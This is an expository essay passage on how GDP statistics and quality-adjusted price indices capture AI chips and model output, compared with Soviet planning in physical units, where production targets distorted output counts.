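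| | What GDP should record | What it does record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Export of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Import of the finished equipment | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | $0 |

When TSMC makes a US-designed chip that is then sold abroad, US customs records no export of goods because the chip was never in the United States. TSMC doesn't pay for the design, so no export of intellectual property is recorded either. The category for goods that a company buys and resells abroad doesn't apply, because the chips are packaged and tested in between. Apple avoids most of this problem by selling iPhones in the United States itself. Only the price it pays its foreign manufacturer counts as an import, so its markup stays in GDP.

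Epoch uses the operating profit that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in for the missing value, and concludes that recent American growth was about 0.3 percentage points a year higher than reported. The true gap would be smaller if some chips enter the country at cost, as they may, but larger because Nvidia also has American expenses that operating profit leaves out. Epoch says the gap could reach almost 2 points a year by the end of 2028, but this projection deserves much less confidence than the first estimate because it assumes that Nvidia's profits will keep growing exponentially.

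BEA, the agency that compiles American GDP, told Epoch that information on such sales is not on customs forms or "available from other sources". The reply, as Epoch quotes it, does not estimate the size of the missing sales. International guidelines already called for counting these sales as American exports when BEA considered doing so in 2014. BEA decided against it, partly because the data were hard to collect and partly because critics objected that counting foreign production as American exports would undermine efforts to bring factories back to the United States. New guidelines from 2025 are more explicit, but BEA took five years to implement the previous set.

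Epoch says the problem seems to have gone unnoticed, but others had nearly identified it. Carpinelli and colleagues warned in a footnote that the accounts might not fully record the income of American firms that produce hardware abroad. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added $160 billion to American output since 2022, of which official GDP had captured only $45 billion. The gap is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that the statistics probably also miss some investment by the five largest builders of data centres, and that including all of it would raise GDP by about 0.4 percent.

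Two checks support Epoch's account. Taiwan follows the international rules and leaves Nvidia's profit out of its exports, so the profit is missing from both countries' GDP and from the world total. It does appear in American gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes and should in theory equal GDP. That measure has its own problems, such as income hidden from tax authorities, and was 0.9 percent below GDP in early 2026.

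Adding Epoch's 0.3 points to the Federal Reserve economists' 0.14 gives less than half a percentage point of growth a year. An error of that size would be serious for anyone setting interest rates, but it is too small to hide explosive growth.

### Early signal or record of investment

Computing power could be an early signal because companies must install chips before they can sell computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building. It rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. On these figures, the rack pays for itself in less than a year, and yearly sales of AI services could soon match the investment. Sales to consumers, governments and foreigners add to GDP directly. So does the computing a company uses to train a new model, if the company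 records it as research. A car company's AI subscription doesn't add to GDP directly, because the price of its cars already includes the cost of the subscription.

The calculation assumes full use at advertised prices, although large customers negotiate their own prices. The authors had no data on how much computing goes to final users and assumed that it was a large share. They expected that the new services could raise GDP noticeably within months, but GDP grew 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with no obvious sign of such an effect.

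A large build-out can also go ahead on expectations alone. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of an AI site at about $41 billion per gigawatt, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. (An older Epoch figure for Amazon's New Carlisle site, $35 billion for 1.1 GW, works out to $32 billion per gigawatt.) He projects that the United States will complete 183 GW by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That is a larger share than canals, railways or electrification took. The technology companies' investment is set to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they increasingly rely on borrowing, which lenders could cut back.

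Even an investment boom of 3.6 percent of GDP would directly add little to growth. If three-quarters of the spending went abroad, the resulting domestic production would be about 0.9 percent of GDP. Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising, so a boom that stayed at 3.6 percent of GDP would add almost nothing after the first few years.

Spending also limits how long capacity can keep growing at its present rate of 2.5-fold a year. If a dollar always bought the same amount of computing, that growth would take American spending from 2.5 percent of today's GDP to nearly all of it in four years. At the record-setting sites, computing power per watt has risen by about 40 percent a year, and computing per dollar would rise as fast if the cost of a gigawatt stayed the same. Even then, spending would have to grow by about 75 percent a year, reaching a quarter of today's GDP after four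 years.

A year or two of very fast growth in computing power therefore mainly reflects investment. If that growth continued for another five or six years, it would be much stronger evidence of explosive growth, because without enormous improvements in chips, only a much larger economy could pay for it. Rental prices may provide evidence sooner. Cloud companies publish hourly rates for AI chips, and if capacity were growing faster than demand, those rates should fall faster than better chips alone would explain.

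## Adjusting for quality: how much output is a better computer?

Suppose companies spend $1 billion on computers this year, the same as last year, but a dollar now buys twice as much performance. If statisticians adjust for performance, their price index falls from 100 to 50. Dividing $1 billion by 0.5 gives $2 billion at last year's prices, so real investment has doubled. But if each computer still costs the same, a count of machines shows no growth.

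Counting operations per second, as Epoch does with H100-equivalents, treats one chip as equal to two chips that are half as fast. Buyers may not value them equally. Statisticians have to use prices to infer what the extra speed is worth, and their methods can give very different answers.

### Two ways to hold quality constant

In the older matched-model method, statisticians record the prices of the same products every month and average the changes. This works well for standard goods. *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP*, by BEA's Landefeld and Grimm (2000), compares the method to pricing strawberries by weight instead of by the box. But a new computer has no price for the month before its launch, so it enters the index only in its second month. If it offers twice the speed for the same price, the index misses that gain unless older models get cheaper in response.

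A hedonic price index instead estimates what each feature is worth. *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* (Wasshausen and Moulton, 2006) gives the example of a $1,000 laptop replaced by a $1,200 model whose processor runs 100 megahertz faster. If buyers pay $3.50 for each extra megahertz, the improvement is worth $350. Subtracting that from $1,200 gives a comparable price of $850, so the price has fallen by 15 percent although the sticker price rose by 20 percent.

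Statisticians can also calculate the whole index with one regression on the prices and features of many models:

ln p = b₀ + b₁ ln(speed) + b₂ ln(memory) + dT

Here p is a model's price, and T is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient d is the change in log price that the features don't explain, so the quality-adjusted price changes by a factor of e^d.

The coefficient b₁ determines how much output a faster computer represents. Suppose every computer doubles in speed while prices and memory stay the same. If a computer that is twice as fast normally sells for twice as much, b₁ is 1. The index then falls by half, and real investment doubles at constant spending, as in the opening example. If it sells for only 41 percent more, b₁ is 0.5, the index falls by 29 percent, and real investment rises by 41 percent. Measuring output in operations per second is equivalent to setting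 b₁ to 1.

### The computer index of 1985

The hedonic method got its name from work on car prices, though others had used similar techniques before. In the late 1930s the researcher Court argued that average list prices ignored how much better cars had become, and he related car prices to features such as power, speed and interior room. In 1961 the economist Zvi Griliches showed a government committee on price statistics that the method could solve problems of quality adjustment most economists had thought intractable. Official statisticians first applied it to computers more than two decades later.

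Before 1985, BEA had no acceptable price index for computers and assumed that their prices never changed. In December 1985 it introduced an index, developed with IBM, that covered processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives. It added personal computers later. The new index raised the measured growth of American output between 1982 and 1988 from 3.8 to 4.1 percent a year.

Wasshausen and Moulton report that BEA's price index for computers fell by an average of 16.9 percent a year from 1959 to 2005. At that rate, a dollar bought about 5,000 times as much computer in 2005 as in 1959.

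Some economists doubted that so steep a fall was meaningful. In a panel discussion with Hulten and others, Edward Denison pointed out that the computer price index had fallen by 91 percent between 1973 and 1988, while prices for business output overall had risen by 138 percent. Denison had long argued that capital goods should be measured by what they cost to make, not by what they can do. By that rule, a company that buys a faster computer for the same price has not invested more.

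The size of the fall in computer prices is fairly well established, though. Landefeld and Grimm list a dozen other studies, which estimate declines of 14 to 40 percent a year. The estimates differ mostly because the studies cover different periods and types of computer. For personal computers in the late 1990s, nearly all the estimates are between 30 and 40 percent.

Quality adjustment had a much smaller effect on GDP growth than on measured computer prices. Between 1995 and 1999, the average price paid for a personal computer fell by about 8 percent a year, while BEA's quality-adjusted index fell by 33 percent. Landefeld and Grimm calculate that this difference added at most a quarter of a percentage point a year to American growth. For 2001 to 2005, Wasshausen and Moulton put the gap at 11.5 percentage points. Computers were about 0.8 percent of GDP, so the effect on growth was less than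 0.1 points (0.8 percent of 11.5).

BEA's switch to chain-weighting, which uses current spending shares, removed some of the growth that the computer index had added. The switch lowered measured growth between 1991 and 1995 by half a percentage point a year, and about three-fifths of that reduction came from falling computer prices. A computer index adds even less to growth in a country that imports its computers, because a steeper fall in prices raises real imports, which are subtracted from GDP, by about as much as real investment.

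### Why official chip prices seemed to stop falling

A matched-model index can capture improvements if old products get cheaper when better ones arrive. This happened in the 1990s. Computers with Pentium I processors, for example, fell in price when the Pentium II came out, because nobody would otherwise have bought them. A study by Ana Aizcorbe and colleagues, which Landefeld and Grimm cite, found that desktop prices fell by 30.6 percent a year on a matched-model index and 31.0 percent on a hedonic one.

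The two methods later diverged for processors. In American producer price data, chips appeared to have almost stopped getting cheaper, even though processors were still improving fast. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, traced this discrepancy to Intel, the dominant maker, which began in the 2000s to leave its posted prices nearly unchanged over a chip's life. Customers got more for their money by switching to newer chips, but an index that tracked the price of each existing chip showed almost no change.

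From 2008 to 2013, the official price index for microprocessors fell by 8 percent a year, while Byrne and colleagues' preferred hedonic index fell by 43 percent a year. If spending on processors had stayed constant over those five years, real output would have risen about 1.5-fold on the official index and 17-fold on the hedonic one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official index, later reconstructed Byrne and colleagues' model in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors* to find out why their index fell so steeply.

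### Two centuries of light and calculation

Nordhaus had already tried a more direct approach, pricing what a machine delivers instead of the machine. In a 1996 history of lighting, he calculated the price of 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more than an hour of light from a 60-watt bulb. It fell from about 40 cents for candlelight in 1800 to about 0.12 cents for a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992. Conventional price indices for lighting rose three- to fivefold over the same period, so they overstated the change in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The time a worker needed to earn that much light fell from more than five hours to less than half a second.

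His 2007 history of computing found even larger gains. Performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard used. The price of computing also fell much faster than official computer indices showed. He later estimated that it fell 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2012. At that rate, a dollar buys about 1,900 times as much computing after ten years, compared with about six times as much computer at the 16.9 percent annual decline in BEA's index.

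The two figures cover different periods and measure different things. BEA prices whole computers, including screens and disk drives, and uses buyers' choices to estimate what extra speed is worth. Nordhaus counts calculations and values each one equally. Counting units this way seems reasonable for light, because a lumen-hour is close to what people want from a lamp, although few people would want a thousand times as much of it. A calculation is further from what people want, since a secretary whose computer becomes a thousand times faster doesn't write a thousand times as many letters.

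### How Korinek and McKelvey get 2,300 percent growth

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a working paper for the Peterson Institute and the Bank of Canada, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) adjust both chips and the output of AI models for quality. They find that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by about 2,300 percent a year in 2024 and 2025.

The calculation starts with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. It converts this electricity into hours of chip time, using each chip type's power rating and its share of the chips in use. Multiplying the hours by rental rates gives imputed spending, which is what the computing would have cost to rent, so it includes chips that companies own and use themselves. The rental rate is the lowest contract rate for each type of chip, held constant over time. Multiplying the hours by each chip's performance gives computing capacity.

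The last layer adjusts for better models and software. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of the computing goes to inference, meaning running models for users, and half to training and research. For inference, they track the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, but answers grew 2.2 times longer each year, so the price per answer fell by about 94 percent a year, or about sixteenfold. For training, they use an earlier estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

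| Layer | 2023 | 2025 | Increase over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed spending on AI computing | $36.9 billion | $219.2 billion | 5.9-fold |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 10.7 million | 9.8-fold |
| Quality-adjusted output (index) | 1 | about 570 | about 570-fold |

Capacity grew by a little over 200 percent a year, so most of the growth in the last row comes from the quality adjustment. Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold a year while its price fell sixteenfold, so inference output grew 39-fold. Training output grew almost ninefold.

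The headline figure is a simple average of these two growth rates. The Fisher formula that BEA uses would give about 1,750 percent a year from the same numbers. The figure also depends on the equal split between inference and training, which the paper bases on anecdotal evidence. If only a third of the computing went to inference, the simple average would be about 1,800 percent.

The inference estimate assumes that the lowest prices on one marketplace represent all inference, including what companies run for themselves. It combines those prices with spending estimated from electricity and chip rents, so it also assumes that AI companies' profit margins stayed roughly stable. Above all, it assumes that an answer from a model at a given benchmark level always counts as the same amount of output. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain,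 but expect growth to remain extraordinary even if they have somewhat overstated quality.

They also propose an "AI GDP", which treats AI as if it were a separate island that sells AI services, builds up trained models, and imports electricity and human labour. Its GDP in 2025 was about $250 billion at current prices, similar to the revenue of American airlines. In chained 2023 dollars it was $31.2 trillion, about as much as the whole American economy produced. As with Trammell's ocean of orange juice, that comparison has little meaning because nobody would have bought that much AI at anything like 2023 prices.

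### Price indices that disagree

Official statistics offer no alternative yet. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) reports that BEA's detailed tables have no category for AI alone. Government agencies don't collect AI prices either. For software that companies write for themselves, Landefeld and Grimm reported in 2000 that BEA based its price index on costs, which assumes almost no growth in productivity. If AI helped programmers write twice as much software at the same cost, output measured with this kind of index would not increase.

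Most independent estimates show prices falling more slowly than Korinek and McKelvey's index. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which accounts for longer answers. They then estimated a hedonic regression with the benchmark score as its only feature. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7 on mathematics problems. On programming tasks it fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but they had only 13 observations, and the data were also consistent with no decline.

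Including every model, not just the best value ones, made the declines smaller. They also varied with quality. On the science questions, the cost of matching the best group of models fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the weakest group. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* likewise suggests a fall in cost of very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring about 27 percent on difficult mathematics problems fell to a third in eight months.

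Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, comes closest to the method of a statistical office. He collected 21,024 posted prices and estimated each model's capability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, his matched-model index fell by 7 percent a year, while his main hedonic index fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

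As with Intel's chips, all of the quality-adjusted decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Prices of existing models hardly moved, and the average price of the models on sale rose. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, two months when such new models entered, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. An earlier version of the paper put the decline at about 52 percent a year, but that estimate included a final month of prices from a different source.

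Much of the disagreement is about which models should count. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each level, whereas Zhu gives every listing equal weight, including models that few people use. When he weighted the 56 models for which he had 2025 usage data by tokens, their quality-adjusted price fell by about 95 percent a year, close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure, though with a very wide margin of error. If buyers move quickly to the best bargains, 40 percent a year is probably too slow for what they buy, but 56 models on one marketplace aren't enough evidence to settle this.

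### Is a benchmark point a unit of output?

Benchmark scores have no natural unit. A rise from 50 to 60 percent may be a much smaller achievement than a rise from 89 to 99 percent. Zhu therefore assumes that

logit(score) = a(θ − d)

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The logit is ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score of s, the same conversion that the Stanford tracker uses for shares.

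His price index depends on the distances between models on this scale, not only on their order. He found signs that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models may be unreliable, possibly because models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one of his methods it reduced the estimated annual price decline from 53 percent to 30 percent. Two researchers could therefore agree on which models are better and still disagree widely about how much AI output has grown.

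A model's score also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) distinguishes between comparing models' scores at a high level of spending and comparing the spending each needs to reach a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, while the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold. About half of the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending.

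A benchmark point is therefore better treated as a feature, like processor speed, than as a unit of output. A hedonic regression can estimate what buyers pay for it, and that amount can change. In Zhu's estimates with all ten linking benchmarks, one standard deviation of extra capability multiplied the price by about 3.5 at the start of the period and 1.9 at the end. Without the six suspect benchmarks, this premium rose slightly instead. Even an accurate estimate of the premium doesn't measure how much work gets done, because a company may use an expensive model to sort email that a cheaper one could sort just as well.

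Completed tasks would be a better unit, because they reflect both quality and the number of tokens used. But Zhu had token counts from only one date, and so could not tell whether the quality-adjusted price per task rose or fell. A useful index would need new token counts every month.

### What the choice of price index does to GDP

On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, spending on AI computing rose from about 0.3 percent of American GDP in 2024 to 0.7 percent in 2025, an average of about 0.5 percent. With chain-weighting over short steps, the contribution of a sector to growth is roughly

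contribution = average share of spending × ln(growth factor)

where a growth factor of 2 means that real output doubled. The logarithm matters because when output grows this fast, most of the increase comes after the price has already fallen. The table applies each price estimate to the same 2.4-fold rise in spending. It treats all AI computing as final output produced in the United States, which greatly overstates the effect on GDP.

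| Price estimate | Fall in price per year | Growth in real AI output | Points added to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6-fold | 0.5 |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 4-fold | 0.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% | 12- to 24-fold | 1.2–1.6 |
| Korinek and McKelvey, inference | 94% | 39-fold | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, full range | 89–99.9% | 22- to 2,200-fold | 1.5–3.8 |

The most extreme estimate adds less than 4 points to growth. Korinek and McKelvey put the upper bound at 2 points for 2024 and 4 points for 2025, assuming all the quality gains pass directly into final output. A single Fisher calculation for the whole of 2025 also gives almost 4 points, but the result falls to about 1.6 when the calculation is done in four quarterly steps. Much of AI's output is also an input to other products, so it doesn't add to GDP directly.

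Korinek and McKelvey accept that past errors in measuring computers and the internet were too small to change the overall picture of growth. They think AI could be different because it may replace human labour instead of only assisting it. Buyers would then compare its price with wages rather than with last year's AI, and the price might stop falling so fast. Spending on AI could become a much larger share of the economy as a result.

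The price index would matter far more at that point. Suppose that all AI output were final goods and services produced domestically, and that the rest of the economy grew by 2 percent a year. If real AI output grew 39-fold a year, AI would have to make up only about 7 percent of spending for total growth to reach 30 percent. If it grew fourfold, as on Zhu's hedonic index, the share would have to be about 18 percent. With AI at 10 percent of spending, the choice of price index could therefore determine whether statisticians reported explosive growth.

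## What Soviet planning in physical units shows

Because price indices can disagree this much, one alternative is to count goods directly. The Soviet Union came closer to this than any other large economy. From 1928 the government ran industry by plan, and managers' pay depended on delivering set amounts of coal, steel or cloth. The Soviet record shows how people distort a physical count when they are rewarded for raising it. But economists also used Soviet physical counts to show that the country's official growth figures were far too high.

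### Tonnes for coal, roubles for most other things

Soviet planners set physical targets for only a few key goods. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison 2000) gives the examples of tons of oil and coal and kilowatt-hours of electricity. Machines and consumer goods were too varied to count together, so planners needed prices to add them up and set their targets in roubles, even though the economy had mostly abolished markets.

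A factory's main target was its gross output (*val* in Russian), the sum of each product's quantity times its price. Planners used the "unchanged prices" of 1926/27 so that factories could not meet the target by raising prices.

Gross output counts many goods more than once. Suppose a mine sells ore for 10 roubles to a steelworks, which sells the steel for 30 roubles to a factory, which sells a tractor for 100 roubles. Gross output is 140 roubles, although the only final product is a tractor worth 100. The gross output target also rewarded waste. If a clothing factory put 90 roubles of cloth into a coat instead of 50, the coat could count for 140 roubles instead of 100, with no extra tailoring.

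New products caused a bigger problem because they had no 1926/27 price. In 1934 alone, officials in Moscow approved more than 39,000 plan prices, 17,000 of them for machinery. For a new product, they usually used the price at the start of mass production, or the average over the first three months. That price reflected the high cost of early production and all the inflation since 1926/27.

Suppose an old lathe has a plan price of 1,000 roubles, and a new one that does 50% more work has a plan price of 4,000. A factory that switches from making 100 old lathes to 50 new ones doubles its gross output, from 100,000 to 200,000 roubles. But the new lathes do only as much work as 75 old ones. Economists call this exaggeration of growth hidden inflation.

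Some reports were false. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Fighting Pencil*, farmers claimed record yields during food shortages. But the Western experts Harrison cites rejected deliberate fabrication as the explanation for the high growth figures and looked for flaws in the method.

### The nail factory and better-documented cases

In the most famous story about Soviet targets, a nail factory made only tiny nails when planners set its target by number, and only huge ones when they switched to weight. Users of Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, traced part of the story to a 1954 cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* (issue 5, page 5). In the cartoon, a worker asks who needs a single gigantic nail, and an official replies that it doesn't matter, because the factory has fulfilled the plan at once. In 1957 *Newsweek* reported the version with small and large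 nails as fact and placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. No one has identified the real factory, if there was one.

There is stronger evidence of the same behaviour elsewhere. The thread cites Michael Ellman's book *Planning Problems in the USSR* on a factory in Tambov that made chemical equipment. Its target was in tonnes, so it avoided switching to better models, which were lighter. The economist Alec Nove collected many such complaints from Soviet sources, including a 1959 complaint by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured their output by weight.

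In all these cases the count could be accurate. The factories produced the reported tonnes, but they changed the product to suit the unit of measurement. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, treats Soviet production statistics as a strong illustration of Goodhart's law, which holds that when officials use an indicator to control behaviour, people's responses distort the indicator.

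### Why managers avoided beating the plan by much

Managers also had a reason to produce less than they could. A manager who met the output target earned a bonus of 40 to 60 percent of monthly salary, and more for exceeding it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*. But planners based the next target on what the factory had achieved, a practice economists call the ratchet effect.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the manager's choice mathematically. In a simplified version, the manager earns a bonus b for each tonne above the target, and planners close a fraction λ of the gap between target and output each year. If the manager discounts the future at a rate r, an extra tonne produced this year is worth only

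b × r / (r + λ)

because it raises later targets and so reduces later bonuses. If r is 10 percent and λ is a half, five-sixths of the bonus disappears. This assumes that planners lower the target again when output falls back. If they never did, a bonus of 100 roubles now would cost 50 roubles every year afterwards, which is worth 500 roubles today at the same discount rate. The manager would do better to hide the spare capacity.

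For his 1957 book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, Joseph Berliner interviewed former Soviet managers living abroad and found that they had routinely bargained for easy targets and kept hidden reserves. Planners could have removed the reason for this by promising not to raise targets, but they could not easily keep such a promise. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) show that the ratchet effect arises when planners cannot commit to how they will revise targets. The Soviet reform of 1965 promised more stable targets and replaced gross output with measures such as sales, but it soon ran into difficulties.

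The economist David Granick argued in 1980 that Soviet statistics showed no ratchet. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* replies that Granick's own sources show one, and that East German planners also adjusted targets partly in response to performance. If the reply is right, output counts overstated how useful the goods were and understated how much the factories could have made.

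### More steel, less to consume

In 1950 the Soviet Union made about 28 million tonnes of steel and the United States made 97 million, but by 1972 the Soviet Union made more. The CIA's *A Comparison of the US and Soviet Economies* (1973) shows that steel output was a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

| Measure, 1972 | Soviet Union compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| Metal-cutting machine tools made | 5 times as many |
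| Steel and cement made | More |
| Industrial production | About two-thirds |
| Gross national product (GNP) | Somewhat more than half |
| Tractors on farms | 46% |
| Consumption per person | About one-third |

(GNP is almost the same as GDP for the Soviet Union.)

Most of the machine tools were standard types, and most of the steel was of simpler grades. Soviet mills couldn't make the wide pipes needed to develop distant oil and gas fields. Factories also wasted a lot of metal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*, outdated machining turned 638 pounds of every ton of steel used for locomotives into scrap. Steel output measured what industry used, including the waste.

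The pattern lasted into the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia, by the Numbers* reports that the Soviet Union ranked first in the world in steel, cement, oil and coal. But it had 42 cars per thousand people, compared with 572 in the United States, according to CIA figures in the Los Angeles Times (1989). The same article put total Soviet output at $2.5 trillion and American output at $4.9 trillion.

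The GNP estimates were less reliable than they looked, though. Harrison lists estimates from the 1980s that put Soviet income per person anywhere from 12 to 57 percent of the American level. The CIA alone had two figures for 1989, 57 percent at American prices and 34 percent at Soviet prices. Nobody disputed the steel figures nearly as much. They were precise, but steel output mattered less to most people than income did, though perhaps not to a government planning to build tanks.

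### Early prices, late prices and the Gerschenkron effect

Measured growth in the 1930s also depends heavily on the prices used to value output. The American economist Abram Bergson recalculated Soviet national income from production costs, excluding taxes and subsidies. Richard Moorsteen did a similar calculation for civilian machinery. Harrison compares their results with the official ones, and the yearly rates follow from his figures.

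| Increase from 1928 to 1937 | Official, at "unchanged" prices | At 1928 prices or costs | At 1937 prices or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 3.9-fold (16% a year) | 2.75-fold (12%) | 1.6-fold (5.5%) |
| Machinery | 11-fold (31% a year) | 18-fold (38%) | 9-fold (28%) |

Measured growth is faster when output is valued at early prices than at late ones, which economists call the Gerschenkron effect. In 1928 Soviet factories made few tractors and vehicles, and these were expensive. By 1937 their prices had fallen by more than half, and their share of machinery output had risen from 1 to 37 percent. Using 1928 prices therefore gives the most weight to the products that grew fastest. The same effect explains why American growth in 1998 reached 37 percent at 1970 prices.

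Estimated growth in Soviet machinery output is above or below the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth depending on the prices used to value the same machines. The Fisher average of the two calculations is about 33 percent a year for machinery and about 9 percent for national income. By this measure, a large country's machinery output grew at an explosive rate for nine years while its economy as a whole did not. Machinery started from a small base, and some of the new production replaced imports. Robot output could likewise grow by 30 percent a year without explosive growth in the whole economy.

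In the table, the official growth of machinery is no higher than the Fisher average, even though new products caused hidden inflation and most new products were machines. Harrison explains that machinery prices were falling, so new machines did not enter the plan at inflated prices. The distortion arose when statisticians added machinery to everything else. Food and clothing prices had risen a lot since 1926/27, but the plan still valued these goods at their old prices. In 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50 percent of industrial output at plan prices but only 35 percent at the prices factories charged. The total could therefore be too high even if each sector's figure was fairly accurate, because the fastest-growing sector had too much weight.

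The same method could also understate growth. Weapons became much cheaper to make during the Second World War, and new models entered the plan at the lower prices. By official figures, defence output in 1944 was 3.1 times its 1940 level, while an independent estimate is 3.9 times.

### How physical series exposed hidden inflation

Western economists had few reliable Soviet prices but plenty of figures for output in tonnes and units. Warren Nutter used 88 series in physical units to estimate machinery output. He and others combined such series with price or cost weights from particular years. They estimated that Soviet industry grew about six- or sevenfold between 1928 and 1955. The official figure was 17-fold, even after correction for small workshops that the 1928 total had left out. Harrison infers from the gap that the "unchanged" prices behind the official figure had in effect risen by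 150 to 200 percent.

A few physical series would not have been enough to measure overall growth. Official industrial output rose by 19 percent between 1940 and 1948. Over the same years, according to the output figures in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Soviet Industrial Output* (2000), steel rose by 2 percent and oil fell by 6 percent, which would suggest that the official figure was too high. But coal rose by 26 percent and electricity by 37 percent, which would suggest that it was too low. Economists needed many series and a way to weight them.

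Physical counts also miss improvements in quality. When Soviet factories replaced a tractor model with one twice as heavy and powerful, Moorsteen counted each new tractor as two old ones. He tracked 191 kinds of machinery and matched old models to new ones in this way, and his growth estimates were higher than Nutter's. Harrison therefore rejects the common assumption that the lowest estimate of Soviet growth must be the most honest.

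Public criticism of the growth figures inside the Soviet Union became possible only with Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. In 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin published an article in the magazine *Novy Mir*, its title roughly translated as "The Cunning Figure". They estimated that national income had grown between six- and sevenfold since 1928, whereas the official figures implied about ninetyfold. Khanin based his estimates partly on physical indicators and has since used electricity output and freight to test China's GDP.

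For the years after 1950, Harrison compares Khanin's growth rates with official ones and the CIA's:

| Growth per year | Official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 10.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| 1960–1965 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 1965–1970 | 7.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 1970–1975 | 5.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 1975–1980 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 1980–1985 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1985–1987 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

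Khanin and the CIA both estimate growth of 3.8 percent a year over the whole period, or roughly a fourfold increase, while the official series rises almost elevenfold. The official series and Khanin's leave out many services, which the CIA includes. All three show a sharp slowdown, even the official series, which badly overstates growth.

The slowdown came despite very heavy investment. From 1973 to 1987 the Soviet Union invested 39 percent of its GDP, but output per person grew by only 1 percent a year. Seven market economies in East Asia invested an average of 25 percent and grew by 5.1 percent. A count of new Soviet factories and machines would have suggested a booming economy, but growth was slow, partly because the country was running out of spare workers to operate them. Robots that could do any job would remove that constraint, but a government could still build the wrong factories.

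### When a count is a target and when it is evidence

A Soviet mine director's bonus depended on tonnes of coal, which gave him a reason to exaggerate output. An economist in Washington could still use the reported tonnage to check the official growth rate, because inflated prices don't affect tonnage and the mine's customers would notice if coal didn't arrive. If mines exaggerated by the same percentage each year, the error would also cancel out of growth rates, though not out of comparisons with American coal output.

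Counts are most trustworthy when the people who report them gain nothing by inflating them. For example, a factory with a target in roubles had no particular reason to exaggerate its electricity use.

Today's counts of chips, robots and power plants are partly targets. Robot makers advertise their shipments, and data-centre builders announce gigawatts to impress investors. If rankings matter enough, ranking firms by the number of humanoids they ship rewards small, cheap robots, and ranking chips by peak operations per second rewards those with too little memory to use that speed. Ranking builders by announced gigawatts rewards projects that may never run at full power. Unitree's complaint that some of Agibot's robots shouldn't count as humanoids shows that firms care about the rankings, though none of this proves that they already design products for them. Some firms instead have reason to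 hide what they have, much like Soviet managers with spare capacity. A Chinese company that fears tighter export controls may prefer not to reveal how many advanced chips it has.

The comparison with the Soviet Union does not hold where buyers can refuse to buy. Soviet planners assigned customers to suppliers and covered the losses of failing factories with subsidies, so a factory could make unwanted goods for years. A company that buys useless chips loses its own money and soon stops buying them. This protection against unwanted output is weaker when governments subsidise production or purchases, or when investors pay for growth in capacity without asking whether anyone uses it.

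Outsiders can also check today's counts in ways that were difficult in the 1930s. If a company claims to have doubled its computing power, its sites should draw more electricity, unless the new chips are much more efficient. Chipmakers' audited revenue should also reflect the sales. Hiding a large exaggeration would require falsifying several unrelated records. GDP figures need the same kind of outside check wherever officials' careers depend on reporting high growth.

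## Checking GDP with satellite images

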